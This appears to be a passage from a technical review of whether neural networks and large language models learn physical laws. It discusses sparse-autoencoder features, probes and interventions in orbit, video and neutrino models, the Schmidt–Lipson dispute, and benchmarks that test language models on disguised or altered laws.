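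Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity followed the flow's enstrophy over time, using Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The best feature reached 0.85. Shuffling the enstrophy values in time gave a threshold of 0.30, which roughly a tenth of all features exceeded, though a figure caption in the paper gives 6%. They concluded that correlation with enstrophy does little to identify the features that matter.

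The shuffled baseline is also too easy to beat because it doesn't account for slow trends. The standard analysis of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's drifting neurons had the same flaw. Enstrophy declines as the simulated flow evolves, so a feature that fades during the run could score highly even if it were unrelated to vortices. The enstrophy of a different simulation would be a fairer baseline.

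The features were consistent across simulations only some of the time. At time step 15, one feature marked similar bands of fluid in two simulations with different viscosities, and other highly ranked features also matched. The resemblance did not last into later steps, and a third simulation showed little coherent activity. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot tell whether the inconsistency comes from Walrus itself or from the limits of using one SAE on one layer.

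These results are consistent with successful steering, because shifting Walrus's activations along one direction could have predictable effects even if no SAE feature lined up with enstrophy.

### Concepts that one output ignores and another uses

IceCube is a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. PolarBERT is a transformer that was trained on simulated IceCube events, then trained further to predict the direction each neutrino came from. It condenses each event into 256 activations, which are the only input to a small output network called the direction head.

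In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) looked for physical concepts in the model's activations, using stricter controls than most. They searched for features on one set of events and tested them on another, then repeated the tests after matching events for brightness, number of light pulses and direction. They also trained four sparse autoencoders. One feature responded to bright events with little noise, and close equivalents appeared in all four.

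The direction head hardly used the feature. Removing it changed the direction error by 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated features that were active equally often. Replacing the whole set of activations with an average changed the output by 56°.

The researchers then trained a second head on the same frozen activations to predict the direction head's error. Bright, clean events are easier to reconstruct, so the second head should need the information that the direction head ignored. The table shows the effect of removing features from one SAE. The last column gives the factor by which (1 + predicted error in degrees) changed.

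| Features removed | Change in direction error | Factor for predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| The bright, clean feature | +0.03° | 1.36 |
| 194 features more active in clean events | −0.02° | 2.18 |
| 135 features more active in noisy events | −0.01° | 0.92 |

The second head also helped identify events with small direction errors. The median error was 51.3° over all events, 20.2° for the brightest 20%, and 3.2° for the 20% that the head rated most reliable.

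Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained this new head to predict error, whereas Liao and Cao trained their new readouts to output the same quantity they later edited. The head's dependence on brightness is therefore more informative, but it shows only what the new head uses.

Another feature shows how a deletion experiment can mislead. Its average activity rose strongly with brightness, and removing it increased the direction error by 15° in bright events. Strengthening it also increased the error, which was lowest when the feature kept its natural value. The researchers think the feature holds the activations in a range that the direction head can use, so the deletion result alone doesn't show that the head relies on brightness. The energy features that Song and colleagues deleted from Qwen3 could have served a similar purpose.

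### Motion in video models

Video models can learn about physics from footage of the real world. V-JEPA, a network from Meta, learns by predicting its own internal descriptions of the hidden parts of a video, rather than their pixels. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested it on pairs of videos, one of which breaks the laws of physics, for example because an object vanishes. V-JEPA picked out the possible video 98% of the time on one benchmark and 62% on another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A version trained on only one week of video also did better than chance.

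Joseph and colleagues used probes to study its successor, V-JEPA 2, and another video model. Probes on the early layers could not tell possible from impossible videos, but accuracy rose sharply about a third of the way through the network, to between 85% and 95%. In videos of a single moving ball, probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but they could read the direction of motion only from the depth at which they could also detect impossible events.

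A textbook simulation would store variables such as direction and reuse them for every task. To test whether the video models do this, the researchers compared the activations that carry direction with those that carry the judgement of what is possible, and found almost no overlap. When they suppressed one kind of short-range attention, direction was still readable with an R² of 0.83, but the accuracy of the judgement fell from 78% to 52%, close to chance. When they suppressed another kind, direction almost disappeared, with an R² of 0.14, but the judgement was still 62% accurate. The judgement therefore does not simply depend on how well a probe can read direction.

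Direction was also spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. Steering along one of them left the decoded direction more than 80° from its target, while steering along all of them brought it within 0.5°. This test measures the probes' output after the edit, which changes, as expected, when every dimension they use is changed. It does not show that the model would predict a different future for the ball.

These networks learned to detect impossible motion without text, but they apparently did not do so by forming the compact variables taught in a mechanics course. Searching only for those variables could miss much of what such a network has learned.

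### What the data and the search already contain

Networks that have read no physics may still have learned from data that physics produced.

| Network | Training data | Where the physics came from |
|---|---|---|
| Spring transformers | Calculated trajectories | The exact solution for a spring |
| Walrus | Simulations | Equations solved by computer |
| PolarBERT | Simulated detector events | Models of particles, light and the detector |
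| GraphCast | ERA5 weather record | Observations combined with a physics program |
| V-JEPA | Natural videos | The world itself |

A law that a network learns from a simulation can be new to the network but not to science, because a programmer has already written it down. The network may also learn the simulation's errors. V-JEPA avoids this problem because it isn't trained on simulations, but Joseph and colleagues used simulated balls to study its successor because they needed to know the balls' true speed and direction.

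Researchers also tend to find what they search for. Kantamneni and colleagues tested three methods from numerical textbooks, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked features by a standard measure of swirling. Researchers also label SAE features with familiar concepts, but most of the 1,024 features in PolarBERT's main SAE matched none of the concepts tested.

PolarBERT also contains a possible example of an unfamiliar concept. One direction in its activations accounted for 98% of the direction head's total sensitivity, summed over many events, and matched no named physical quantity. It could be a useful concept that physicists lack, or a by-product of summing over very different events, since it captured none of the sensitivity for the typical event.

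### The dispute over Schmidt and Lipson's system

An earlier dispute shows how a search can contain part of its answer even without a neural network. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) filmed pendulums and sliding masses and used a program to search for formulas describing the motion. The program combined building blocks such as addition, multiplication and sine at random, kept the formulas that fitted best, and varied them further. It found energy laws, Lagrangians and Newton's second law. They wrote that it did so "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

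The program needed a way to reject trivial answers. The formula sin²x + cos²x never changes, for example, but it says nothing about a pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a formula to predict how the measured variables change relative to each other. If f(x, y) stays constant during the motion, small changes must satisfy

f_x Δx + f_y Δy = 0

where f_x and f_y are the rates at which f changes with x and with y. A good formula therefore predicts the ratio Δx/Δy, which the program can check against the data.

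Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, raised two objections. The first was that the published version for more than two variables cannot work. It compares the measured ratio dx/dy with P/Q, where

P = f_y + f_x (dx/dy) and Q = f_x + f_y (dy/dx)

Multiplying Q by dx/dy gives P, whatever f is. The ratio P/Q therefore always equals dx/dy, and every formula gets a perfect score.

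The program did find real laws, so Hillar and Sommer tried to reconstruct the criterion it must have used. Their second objection was that this criterion already contains mechanics. For a position x, its velocity v and its acceleration a, the reconstruction favours formulas that satisfy

a f_v + v f_x = 0

For the unit spring, the acceleration a is −x. The energy, (v² + x²)/2, has f_v = v and f_x = x, so the left side of the criterion is −xv + vx, which is zero. If the plus sign in the criterion is changed to a minus, the Lagrangian, (v² − x²)/2, satisfies it instead of the energy. Hillar and Sommer argue that the plus version follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics, and that the minus version amounts to Newton's second law.

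The objection is weak for the energy of a single spring. There the first version requires only that f stay constant over time, which is the definition of a conserved quantity and would apply in a world with different laws. The objection is stronger for systems with several moving parts. If two unit masses are joined by a spring and the criterion pairs the first mass's position with its velocity, total energy passes but total momentum fails, although both are conserved. The criterion therefore favours energy for a reason that comes from mechanics. The Lagrangian is the clearest case, because it is not conserved, so a general search for constants would not find it.

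*Science* rejected the comment, which had first circulated in 2009 as *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. The bibliography that lists this early version also lists a rebuttal by Schmidt. The reconstruction of what the program did is still an inference.

Schmidt and Lipson acknowledged that the choice of variables influences the result. Given only a pendulum's position, the program found the equation of a circle. It found energy laws when given velocities and Newton's second law when given accelerations. It also returned about ten formulas for each system, and the researchers chose the final one by hand.

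Neural networks depend on similar choices by their designers. Kantamneni and colleagues gave their transformers velocity as well as position, so the networks did not have to work out that position alone cannot predict a spring's motion. PolarBERT's first stage of training included predicting the total charge recorded in each event, a measure of the event's brightness. A probe could read that charge with an R² of 0.997 after this stage and 0.960 after further training on direction. The network encoded brightness so well at least partly because its designers had trained it to predict charge.

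## Accurate prediction without the underlying law

A network trained only on motion cannot recall a law from textbooks, but it may forecast well without having learned one, because a flexible enough curve can fit many orbits. A transfer test can help show whether the network has learned the law. Researchers give the trained network a few examples of a new task that depends on the same law. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, determines both a planet's path and the force on it. A network that forecasts paths by using the law should quickly learn to output forces, while one that has learned only the shapes of paths should struggle.

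Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a measurement called the inductive-bias probe. It examines what a network learns from new data and, despite its name, doesn't read activations. This avoids the problem of quantities that can be read from the activations but that the network doesn't use.

### How the inductive-bias probe works

A handful of examples always fits many rules, so a learner has to favour some over others. This tendency is called its inductive bias. The probe tests whether this bias follows the state of the system, meaning the quantities that determine what happens next.

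For a spring of known stiffness, the state is the position and velocity of the mass. Suppose one recorded history covers ten cycles and another covers three, but both end at x = 0.6 with v = 0.8. If a researcher trains the network to output any new quantity that depends only on the state, the network should give the same answer for both histories. Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to a planet and its sun in five steps.

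1. Define the state as six numbers: the relative position and relative velocity, with two components each, and the two masses.
2. Invent a quantity that is a randomly weighted sum of these numbers, and calculate it for 100 examples. Repeat this to make 100 small datasets.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Take two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, and measure how closely the predictions for them agree across all the copies: I(x₁, x₂) = −average of [m(x₁) − m(x₂)]², where m(x) is a copy's prediction.
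5. Repeat the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. Group the pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of I, and average the network's value within each group.

If the network generalises from the state as the oracle does, the two values match in every group, and plotting one against the other gives a 45-degree line. The probe does not score accuracy, because many functions fit 100 examples and none is uniquely correct.

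### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens in total. Each system had a sun and up to ten planets. Each sequence listed their positions at regular intervals, one week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network predicted a position by choosing bins.

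The transformer's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, but the paper's error figures imply that repeating the last position would score about 0.998 relative to guessing each orbit's average. The errors are more informative than R². One step ahead, the transformer's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

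The same network did poorly on the inductive-bias probe. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had length 1. The predictions were poor, although the target was easy for a planet like Earth. Earth's orbit is nearly circular, so its scaled force stays between about 0.93 and 1, and an arrow of fixed length pointing at the sun would have been almost right. The network may therefore have failed at basic geometry rather than at gravity.

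In a third test, Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind the predictions. They fine-tuned the network to output the strength of the force in about 10,000 single-planet systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. The table gives each formula up to a constant factor, with m₁ and m₂ for the masses and r for the distance between them.

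| Source of the forces | Fitted formula |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

For comparison, the researchers ran the search on an oracle that received the true state and averaged the forces of the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

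All five samples in the table came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. When a program fits one function five times and returns five unrelated formulas, the most likely explanation is that no short formula fits it well. The table gives weaker support to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The result is still good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law.

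### Did the network have enough information?

The comparison with the oracle is not quite fair, because the oracle received each planet's mass and the network received only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around the same sun. The network therefore had almost no way to work out a planet's mass, and even perfect knowledge of Newton's laws would not have been enough to calculate the strength of the force from positions alone.

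Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In principle, the network could learn each orbit's constant from those two values and would then only need to vary the force with distance. But it would have to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits, so the task tests memory as well as physics.

A further experiment in the paper gives a better answer. The researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, measured from their common centre of mass. Both bodies move noticeably, so their masses can be worked out from their orbits. The ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their total mass. The new network also did poorly on an easier version of the probe, and the fitted law was m₁/e^r. The missing masses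 therefore don't explain the whole failure.

### Language models that already know Newton's law

The paper also tested whether three general-purpose language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) would apply Newton's law, which they had certainly read. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the other outcomes. The prompt did not say that the outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force.

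The task required little calculation, as the published example shows. At the position (−26.06, −7.01), r² is about 728 and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, so their product is about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657. Dividing 0.0212 by 657 gives an outcome of about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, 11% more than the first. One example is enough to determine the constant, and the other nine can confirm the rule.

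Most of the models' predictions were poor. The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gives the fitted laws as m₁ for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. None includes the distance.

These formulas require careful interpretation because the prompts never stated the masses and the experiment used only five solar systems. When distances are similar, the ten given outcomes are larger in systems with heavier bodies. A model that simply repeated their average would make predictions that depended on the masses but not on the distance. The formulas could therefore result from filling in typical values, so they don't show that the models had learned a strange law of gravity.

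The models had learned the law but did not recognise it in the data. A prompt stating that the outcomes were forces would have shown whether they failed to recognise the quantity or failed to do the arithmetic, but Vafa and colleagues did not report one. Newer models may do better.

### Why the orbit network failed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked to the transformer's design for the cause of the failure and changed three things.

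The first was the bins, whose order the network had to learn in training. Each of the 7,000 tokens started with a random embedding, so nothing indicated that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. When Liu, Sanborn and colleagues probed the released network's embeddings for the coordinates, they got an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit in real space became four blurred clouds in the embeddings. A network that represented positions this poorly would struggle to calculate distances, let alone an inverse-square force. This also fits its failure to output arrows that pointed at the sun.

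The embeddings are only one part of the network, though, and later layers may have rebuilt part of the map. The network's forecasts were very precise, so it must have had accurate information about position in some form. The researchers acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

They studied the effect of the bins on the simpler motion of a mass on a spring. For V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map followed

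1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Halving the number of bins cut the error by about 60%. Doubling the data cut it by about 55%, but the improvement slowed with much more data. The simplest solution was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Continuous coordinates caused a new problem, which the second change addressed. A network that forecasts many steps feeds each prediction back in as input, so small errors accumulate, and planets in these forecasts often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues added random noise to the positions in the training histories so that the network learned to handle imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, bins could give better forecasts when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues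 had preferred them.

These two changes produced accurate forecasts but not Newton's law. The third change shortened the context, the history available to the network, from 100 positions to two.

### From ellipses to forces

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. A forecaster can use this by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, without calculating any force. Newton's approach needs only the current position and the previous one, provided that the time step Δt is short. If the sun's mass and the gravitational constant multiply to 1, as they did in this experiment, the rule is approximately

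next = 2 × current − previous − Δt² × current/r³

For example, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step of 0.2 earlier. Continuing in a straight line would take it to x = 1.020. The force term subtracts 0.04, which gives 0.980, the correct value to three decimal places.

To find out which approach the networks had taken, the researchers fitted linear probes throughout each one. For Newton's approach, they probed for the strength of the force and its two components. For Kepler's, they probed for the long and short half-widths of the ellipse, and for a vector that points to where the planet comes closest to the sun and is longer for more stretched orbits.

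| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Probe R² for the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Forecast error | Larger | Smaller |

As the context grew, the scores for the ellipse gradually rose while the scores for force gradually fell. The networks with the strongest force signal made worse forecasts, so a researcher who picked the most accurate network would have chosen one that fitted an ellipse.

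The force scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Newton's rule can be rearranged to give the force:

force = (next − 2 × current + previous)/Δt²

In this experiment, the force is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's activations contain the two positions it received and an accurate forecast of the next, a linear probe can combine them into the components of the force, regardless of how the network made its forecast. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But the strength depends only on the current position, and a linear probe can partly recover such functions even from an untrained network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues report no baseline from an untrained network for these probes.

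They also report no interventions, so it is unknown whether the networks use the force signal. They did not repeat the transfer test of Vafa and colleagues, which would be a natural next step. If the short-context network computes forces, it should learn to output them from far fewer examples than the long-context network would.

A sudden push would also distinguish the two approaches. If a push raised the speed of the planet on the circular orbit by 10%, its new orbit would take about 42% longer. A network that uses only the last two positions should follow the new orbit once both positions come after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to its whole history should keep making errors for many steps, because that history still includes positions from the old orbit.

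### How much of the law did the designers supply?

Under Newton's second law, acceleration depends on force, so two successive positions are enough to predict the next one. Limiting the context to two positions builds this fact into the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues chose the limit because they already knew the law. With an unknown system, researchers would not know the right context length in advance, and choosing it by forecast accuracy would have led them to the long context.

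The designers specified the kind of law to look for, but the network had to learn from the orbits that the force points at the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Similarly, Schmidt and Lipson's program found energy laws in data, using a search criterion that already favoured them.

The result also depended partly on the simplified data. In this experiment every sun had the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the mass tenfold. Two positions are not enough to determine the mass of an unfamiliar sun, because a planet that has just passed through the same two points would curve more sharply around a heavier sun. A network would need at least three positions to predict orbits in the original data, so the short-context design could not have worked there without changes.

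The original network may also have failed to learn forces partly because half of its training data used six-month intervals. Earth travels halfway round the sun in that time, and Newton's rule for short steps is very inaccurate over such a distance. For a circular orbit of radius 1, it would put the planet at x = −6.87 instead of −1. Fitting an ellipse works for intervals of any length, so it suited this half of the data better than calculating forces.

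Scale may also matter. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that a model with 109 million parameters is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, and that a larger one might succeed. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues made changes that had large effects without any increase in scale.

### Can a network hold a law and still fail the test?

Failing a transfer test does not prove that a network has not learned the law. The network might contain the right structure but fail to use it in an unfamiliar situation, or fine-tuning on 100 examples might find an easier way to fit them.

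A related case shows that the first of these can happen. In 2024, Vafa and others trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and reconstructed a street map from the routes they generated. The map was full of impossible streets, and the researchers concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the most accurate of these networks and could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. Changing the network's internal representation of that position to another intersection usually changed the next turn to suit the new location, so the network was using its map.

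The errors occurred because the network stored thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. On unusually long routes, the signal for the true position weakened, and a similar direction could dominate. In the stress test, the network made an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides, and strengthening the correct signal reduced this to 2.7%. The network therefore produced incoherent outputs from a largely correct map.

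The inductive-bias probe can also fail to detect useful knowledge. Vafa and colleagues applied it to transformers trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. A trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But when the researchers fine-tuned both to report which colour had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, which shows that pretraining had taught the model something about the board.

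One reason may be that the Othello version of the probe gives every board a random label. A network that represents each square accurately will tend to give similar labels to boards that share most of their pieces, which lowers its score. Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, which also contained an accurate map.

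Nobody has found Newton's law inside the orbit network, so these cases aren't evidence that it learned the law. But they are a reason to follow a failed transfer test with a search of the activations and an intervention. A success would be easier to interpret, because to pass the test a network must both contain the relevant structure and use it.

### Testing a law from the inside

*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) combined a behavioural test of a known law with interventions. The model was a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that predicts a radar signal from the positions of 53 markers on a walking person. The Doppler law gives the radar's frequency shift as f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. Neither f nor v appears explicitly in the training data.

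The researchers altered recorded walks by multiplying only the motion towards or away from the radar by a factor α. By the Doppler law, the average frequency shift should also change by the factor α. They measured how much the network's output actually changed, s(α), and calculated

score = 1 − Σ[s(α) − α]² / Σ[α − mean α]²

in which a perfect match gives 1. The exact law-side values came from the marker data and are only approximately equal to α. The network scored 0.988. It also responded little to sideways motion, which should not affect the frequency.

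Chen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible by running it on the original walk with the activations of selected components replaced by those from the altered walk. Replacing nine of its 18 components gave a score of about 0.90, or 91% of the original. Replacing the other nine gave about −2.5, so they contributed little of the response. Activations from altered versions of unrelated moments also failed to reproduce the response, so the result depended on the content of the activations.

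Further tests suggested how the network obtains speed from positions. A probe could barely read speed before the layer that compares different moments (R² of 0.02), but could read it from the combined output of the selected attention heads (R² of 0.76). Changing which moments the heads attended to reproduced much more of the response than changing the information they carried. The researchers suggest that the heads compare earlier and later positions and adjust the gap between them according to the speed.

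This is more direct evidence of use than a probe score, but it does not fully distinguish a law from an approximation. The fastest training motion was 2.24 metres per second and the radar can resolve speeds only up to 2.6, so the main test used factors between −1.16 and 1.16, at most 16% beyond the trained speeds. A good approximation could also be nearly linear over that range. With larger factors the network departed from the law, and Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was the radar's limit, the lack of training data or both. The Doppler law is also a single straight-line relation that the researchers chose in advance, so it is an easier target than gravity.

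## Tests with disguised and altered laws

The orbit and radar networks could learn physics only from the data that researchers gave them. A large language model was also trained on textbooks, so a test of whether it can infer a law must prevent it from succeeding by recall. Researchers have tried disguising the system, by removing the words that indicate which law applies, and altering the law itself so that the textbook answer is wrong.

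Disguising a law is a weaker test than altering it, because the textbook law is still the right answer and a model that recognises it from the numbers will pass. When the law has been altered, a model that relies on the textbook version will get the wrong answer.

In most of these tests, the model chooses the conditions of each experiment and a simulator returns the result. After a limited number of experiments, the model has to submit a formula.

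### Hiding what the system is

Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, turned 97 physics problems into simulated experiments and tested three language models on them at four levels, each giving less information than the last. At the first level, the model gets a description of the set-up and the name and meaning of every variable. The second level removes the description, the third also removes the meanings, and the fourth also replaces names such as m and v with var_1 and var_2. The model can run up to 100 experiments at every level.

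| Information removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| Description | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Description and meanings | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Description, meanings and names | 31% | 28% | 12% |

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The relevant result is the drop of about half for each model. The full description can help a model recall the equation, but it often also contains enough information to derive it from known principles without any experiments, so the drop doesn't measure recall alone.

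Two of the models partly made up for the missing words by experimenting more. In successful runs, Gemini's average rose from about 11 experiments to 21 as it was given less information, and o4-mini's rose from 7 to 20. This worked only for simpler problems, and neither model solved any problem with ten or more variables unless it had all the information.

These models sometimes succeeded at the last level, so they did not always depend on the wording, but they may still have recognised a textbook law. For example, an output that doubles when var_1 or var_2 doubles, and falls to a quarter when var_3 doubles, follows the familiar pattern of gravity or the force between electric charges.

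Chen, Piękos and colleagues also found problems that a model solved when given little information but failed when given more. They conclude that models do not use prior knowledge consistently. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again.

### Changing the formula

Some tests rewrite a known equation, which goes slightly further than disguising it. LLM-SRBench, which Shojaee and colleagues released in 2025, has 111 rewritten laws and 128 synthetic equations. A rewrite might turn the formula for kinetic energy, E = mv²/2, into one for speed, v = √(2E/m). Zheng, Tam and colleagues object in *NewtonBench* (2025) that a model can recall the original and rearrange it. Synthetic equations avoid this problem, but they describe nothing in nature, so a model's knowledge of physics has little effect on whether it finds them.

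NewtonBench is designed so that remembered answers are wrong but the laws still make physical sense. It changes exponents or operators in 12 real laws to produce 108 altered ones. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2, with new units for the constant so that the formula's units still match. Easy laws are one or two changes away from the original, medium laws add one or two changes to an easy law, and hard laws add one or two to a medium law.

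Each altered law appears in three tasks, once alone, once in a simple system and once in a complex one, for a total of 324 tasks. In a system, other equations come between the model's inputs and the result it sees. The prompt gives those equations, but the model has to separate their effects from those of the hidden law. The table shows how often four of the 11 models found the right formula without a tool for running code.

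| Model | Easy law, alone | Hard law, alone | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.9% | 23.6% | 0.7% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

All four models also date from 2025 and have successors. A model that only recalled the original laws would score zero, so GPT-5 did more than recall them. If it had been guessing at small edits to familiar formulas, its accuracy should have fallen as the edits accumulated, but it hardly fell on laws presented alone. The much steeper fall for Qwen3-235B is harder to interpret because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, the harder laws are both more complicated and less familiar.

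Surrounding a hard law with other equations hurt GPT-5's performance far more than altering the law did. Most of its failures therefore seem to come from trouble isolating one relation among several, which would be a problem with real laws too.

Adding random error at a level of 0.0001 cut the accuracy of GPT-5-mini by 12–16%, a surprisingly large effect. When the distance doubles, an inverse-square force falls by a factor of 4, and a force with exponent 1.5 falls by a factor of 2.83. If the noise is proportional to the reading, an error of one part in ten thousand cannot hide that difference. The noisy data were probably still good enough to identify many of the laws, and the model may have been relying on near-exact matches to find them.

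### Forces that need a new idea

NewtonBench tells the model which variables to vary. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that this leaves out much of what scientists do, which is to work out what matters. They also describe NewtonBench as changing only the parameters of known laws, which slightly understates its alterations, since some change the operators.

One benchmark has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one world, the force fades exponentially at long range. In another, it alternates between attraction and repulsion, and in a third, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The prompt includes a warning that the laws may differ from those of our universe. The model has up to 16 rounds to place particles, choose when to measure them and study the noisy results. It then submits a short explanation of the physics and a program that predicts the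 motion.

A model passes a world only if its squared prediction error is below 10% of the variance of the motion and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model marks the explanation against a human-written rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the time on a single attempt and passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 22% and 36%. None of the other nine models passed more than two worlds. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both leading models.

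The explanation requirement was necessary. In one world, the force weakens with distance more slowly than an inverse-square force. Qwen3.5 submitted the inverse-square law anyway, and its predictions passed with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The run failed because the explanation scored 0.5. A recalled law can pass a prediction test in a world where it is wrong if the test orbits don't cover distances at which the two laws differ much.

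Some of the successes are also less novel than they look. In the simplest world, the force is proportional to 1/r. Claude Opus 4.7 found this and explained that it is the two-dimensional form of Newtonian gravity, including the usual factor of 1/(2π). That result is also in textbooks, so after rejecting the familiar three-dimensional law, the model recognised another familiar law. Several other worlds use established ideas, such as the Yukawa potential and the Hubble flow, and one has an ordinary inverse-square force. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that they curated these worlds and that the physics is not genuinely new.

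### A strong prior or a failure to infer?

Failures are ambiguous as well, because a strong prior for the textbook law can delay a model's switch to another law without preventing it. A wrong answer after 16 rounds doesn't show whether the model needed more rounds or could never have found the law.

In the DiscoverPhysics world with invisible particles, no run by either leading model proposed that they existed. The transcript of one run shows that Claude Opus 4.7 measured accelerations near the visible particles that were 6.7 times what its own model of the world predicted, but attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three kinds of particle, two of its runs worked out that the particles pull with different strengths, then discarded the idea as overfitting. In both worlds, Claude found evidence for the right answer and rejected it, which is what a strong prior would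 produce.

Other failures came from faulty programs or poorly chosen measurements, not from priors. In the inverse-square world, GPT-5.5 identified the correct force in four out of five runs, but its programs failed when a test particle passed straight through the centre. In the world where the force reverses, one run of Claude Opus 4.7 measured over long periods and found the reversal within four rounds. Another run of the same model measured only over very short periods, during which the force hardly changes, and concluded that the force was constant.

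Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort 50 failed runs, including 30 of its own, by cause. It attributed 15 of the failures to never considering the right kind of law. When it sorted the same runs by the stage at which the reasoning went wrong, it put only eight in a nearly identical category, so the counts are a rough guide at best.

Telling a model that the laws may be different should weaken its prior, but it may also encourage the model to invent anomalies. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) checks for this by including a control scene with ordinary physics alongside 14 scenes that each change one law. Any anomaly the model claims to find in the control scene is a false discovery.

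### Parallel worlds described in words

Numbers and technical terms can themselves be cues to memorised physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) avoids both by describing imaginary worlds in everyday language. In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The test gives the model 12 observations but not the rule itself. One observation is that a block moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it.

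The model then works through four stages, each in a new session that contains only its earlier written answers. It proposes rules, rewrites them so someone else could apply them, predicts what will happen in new situations, and checks its work for errors. Zhang ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five times each in three worlds. Newer models have since overtaken all three models.

| World | Rule | Runs passed |
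|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force sets velocity, not acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | An object's elements determine its natural motion | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second | 0 of 15 |

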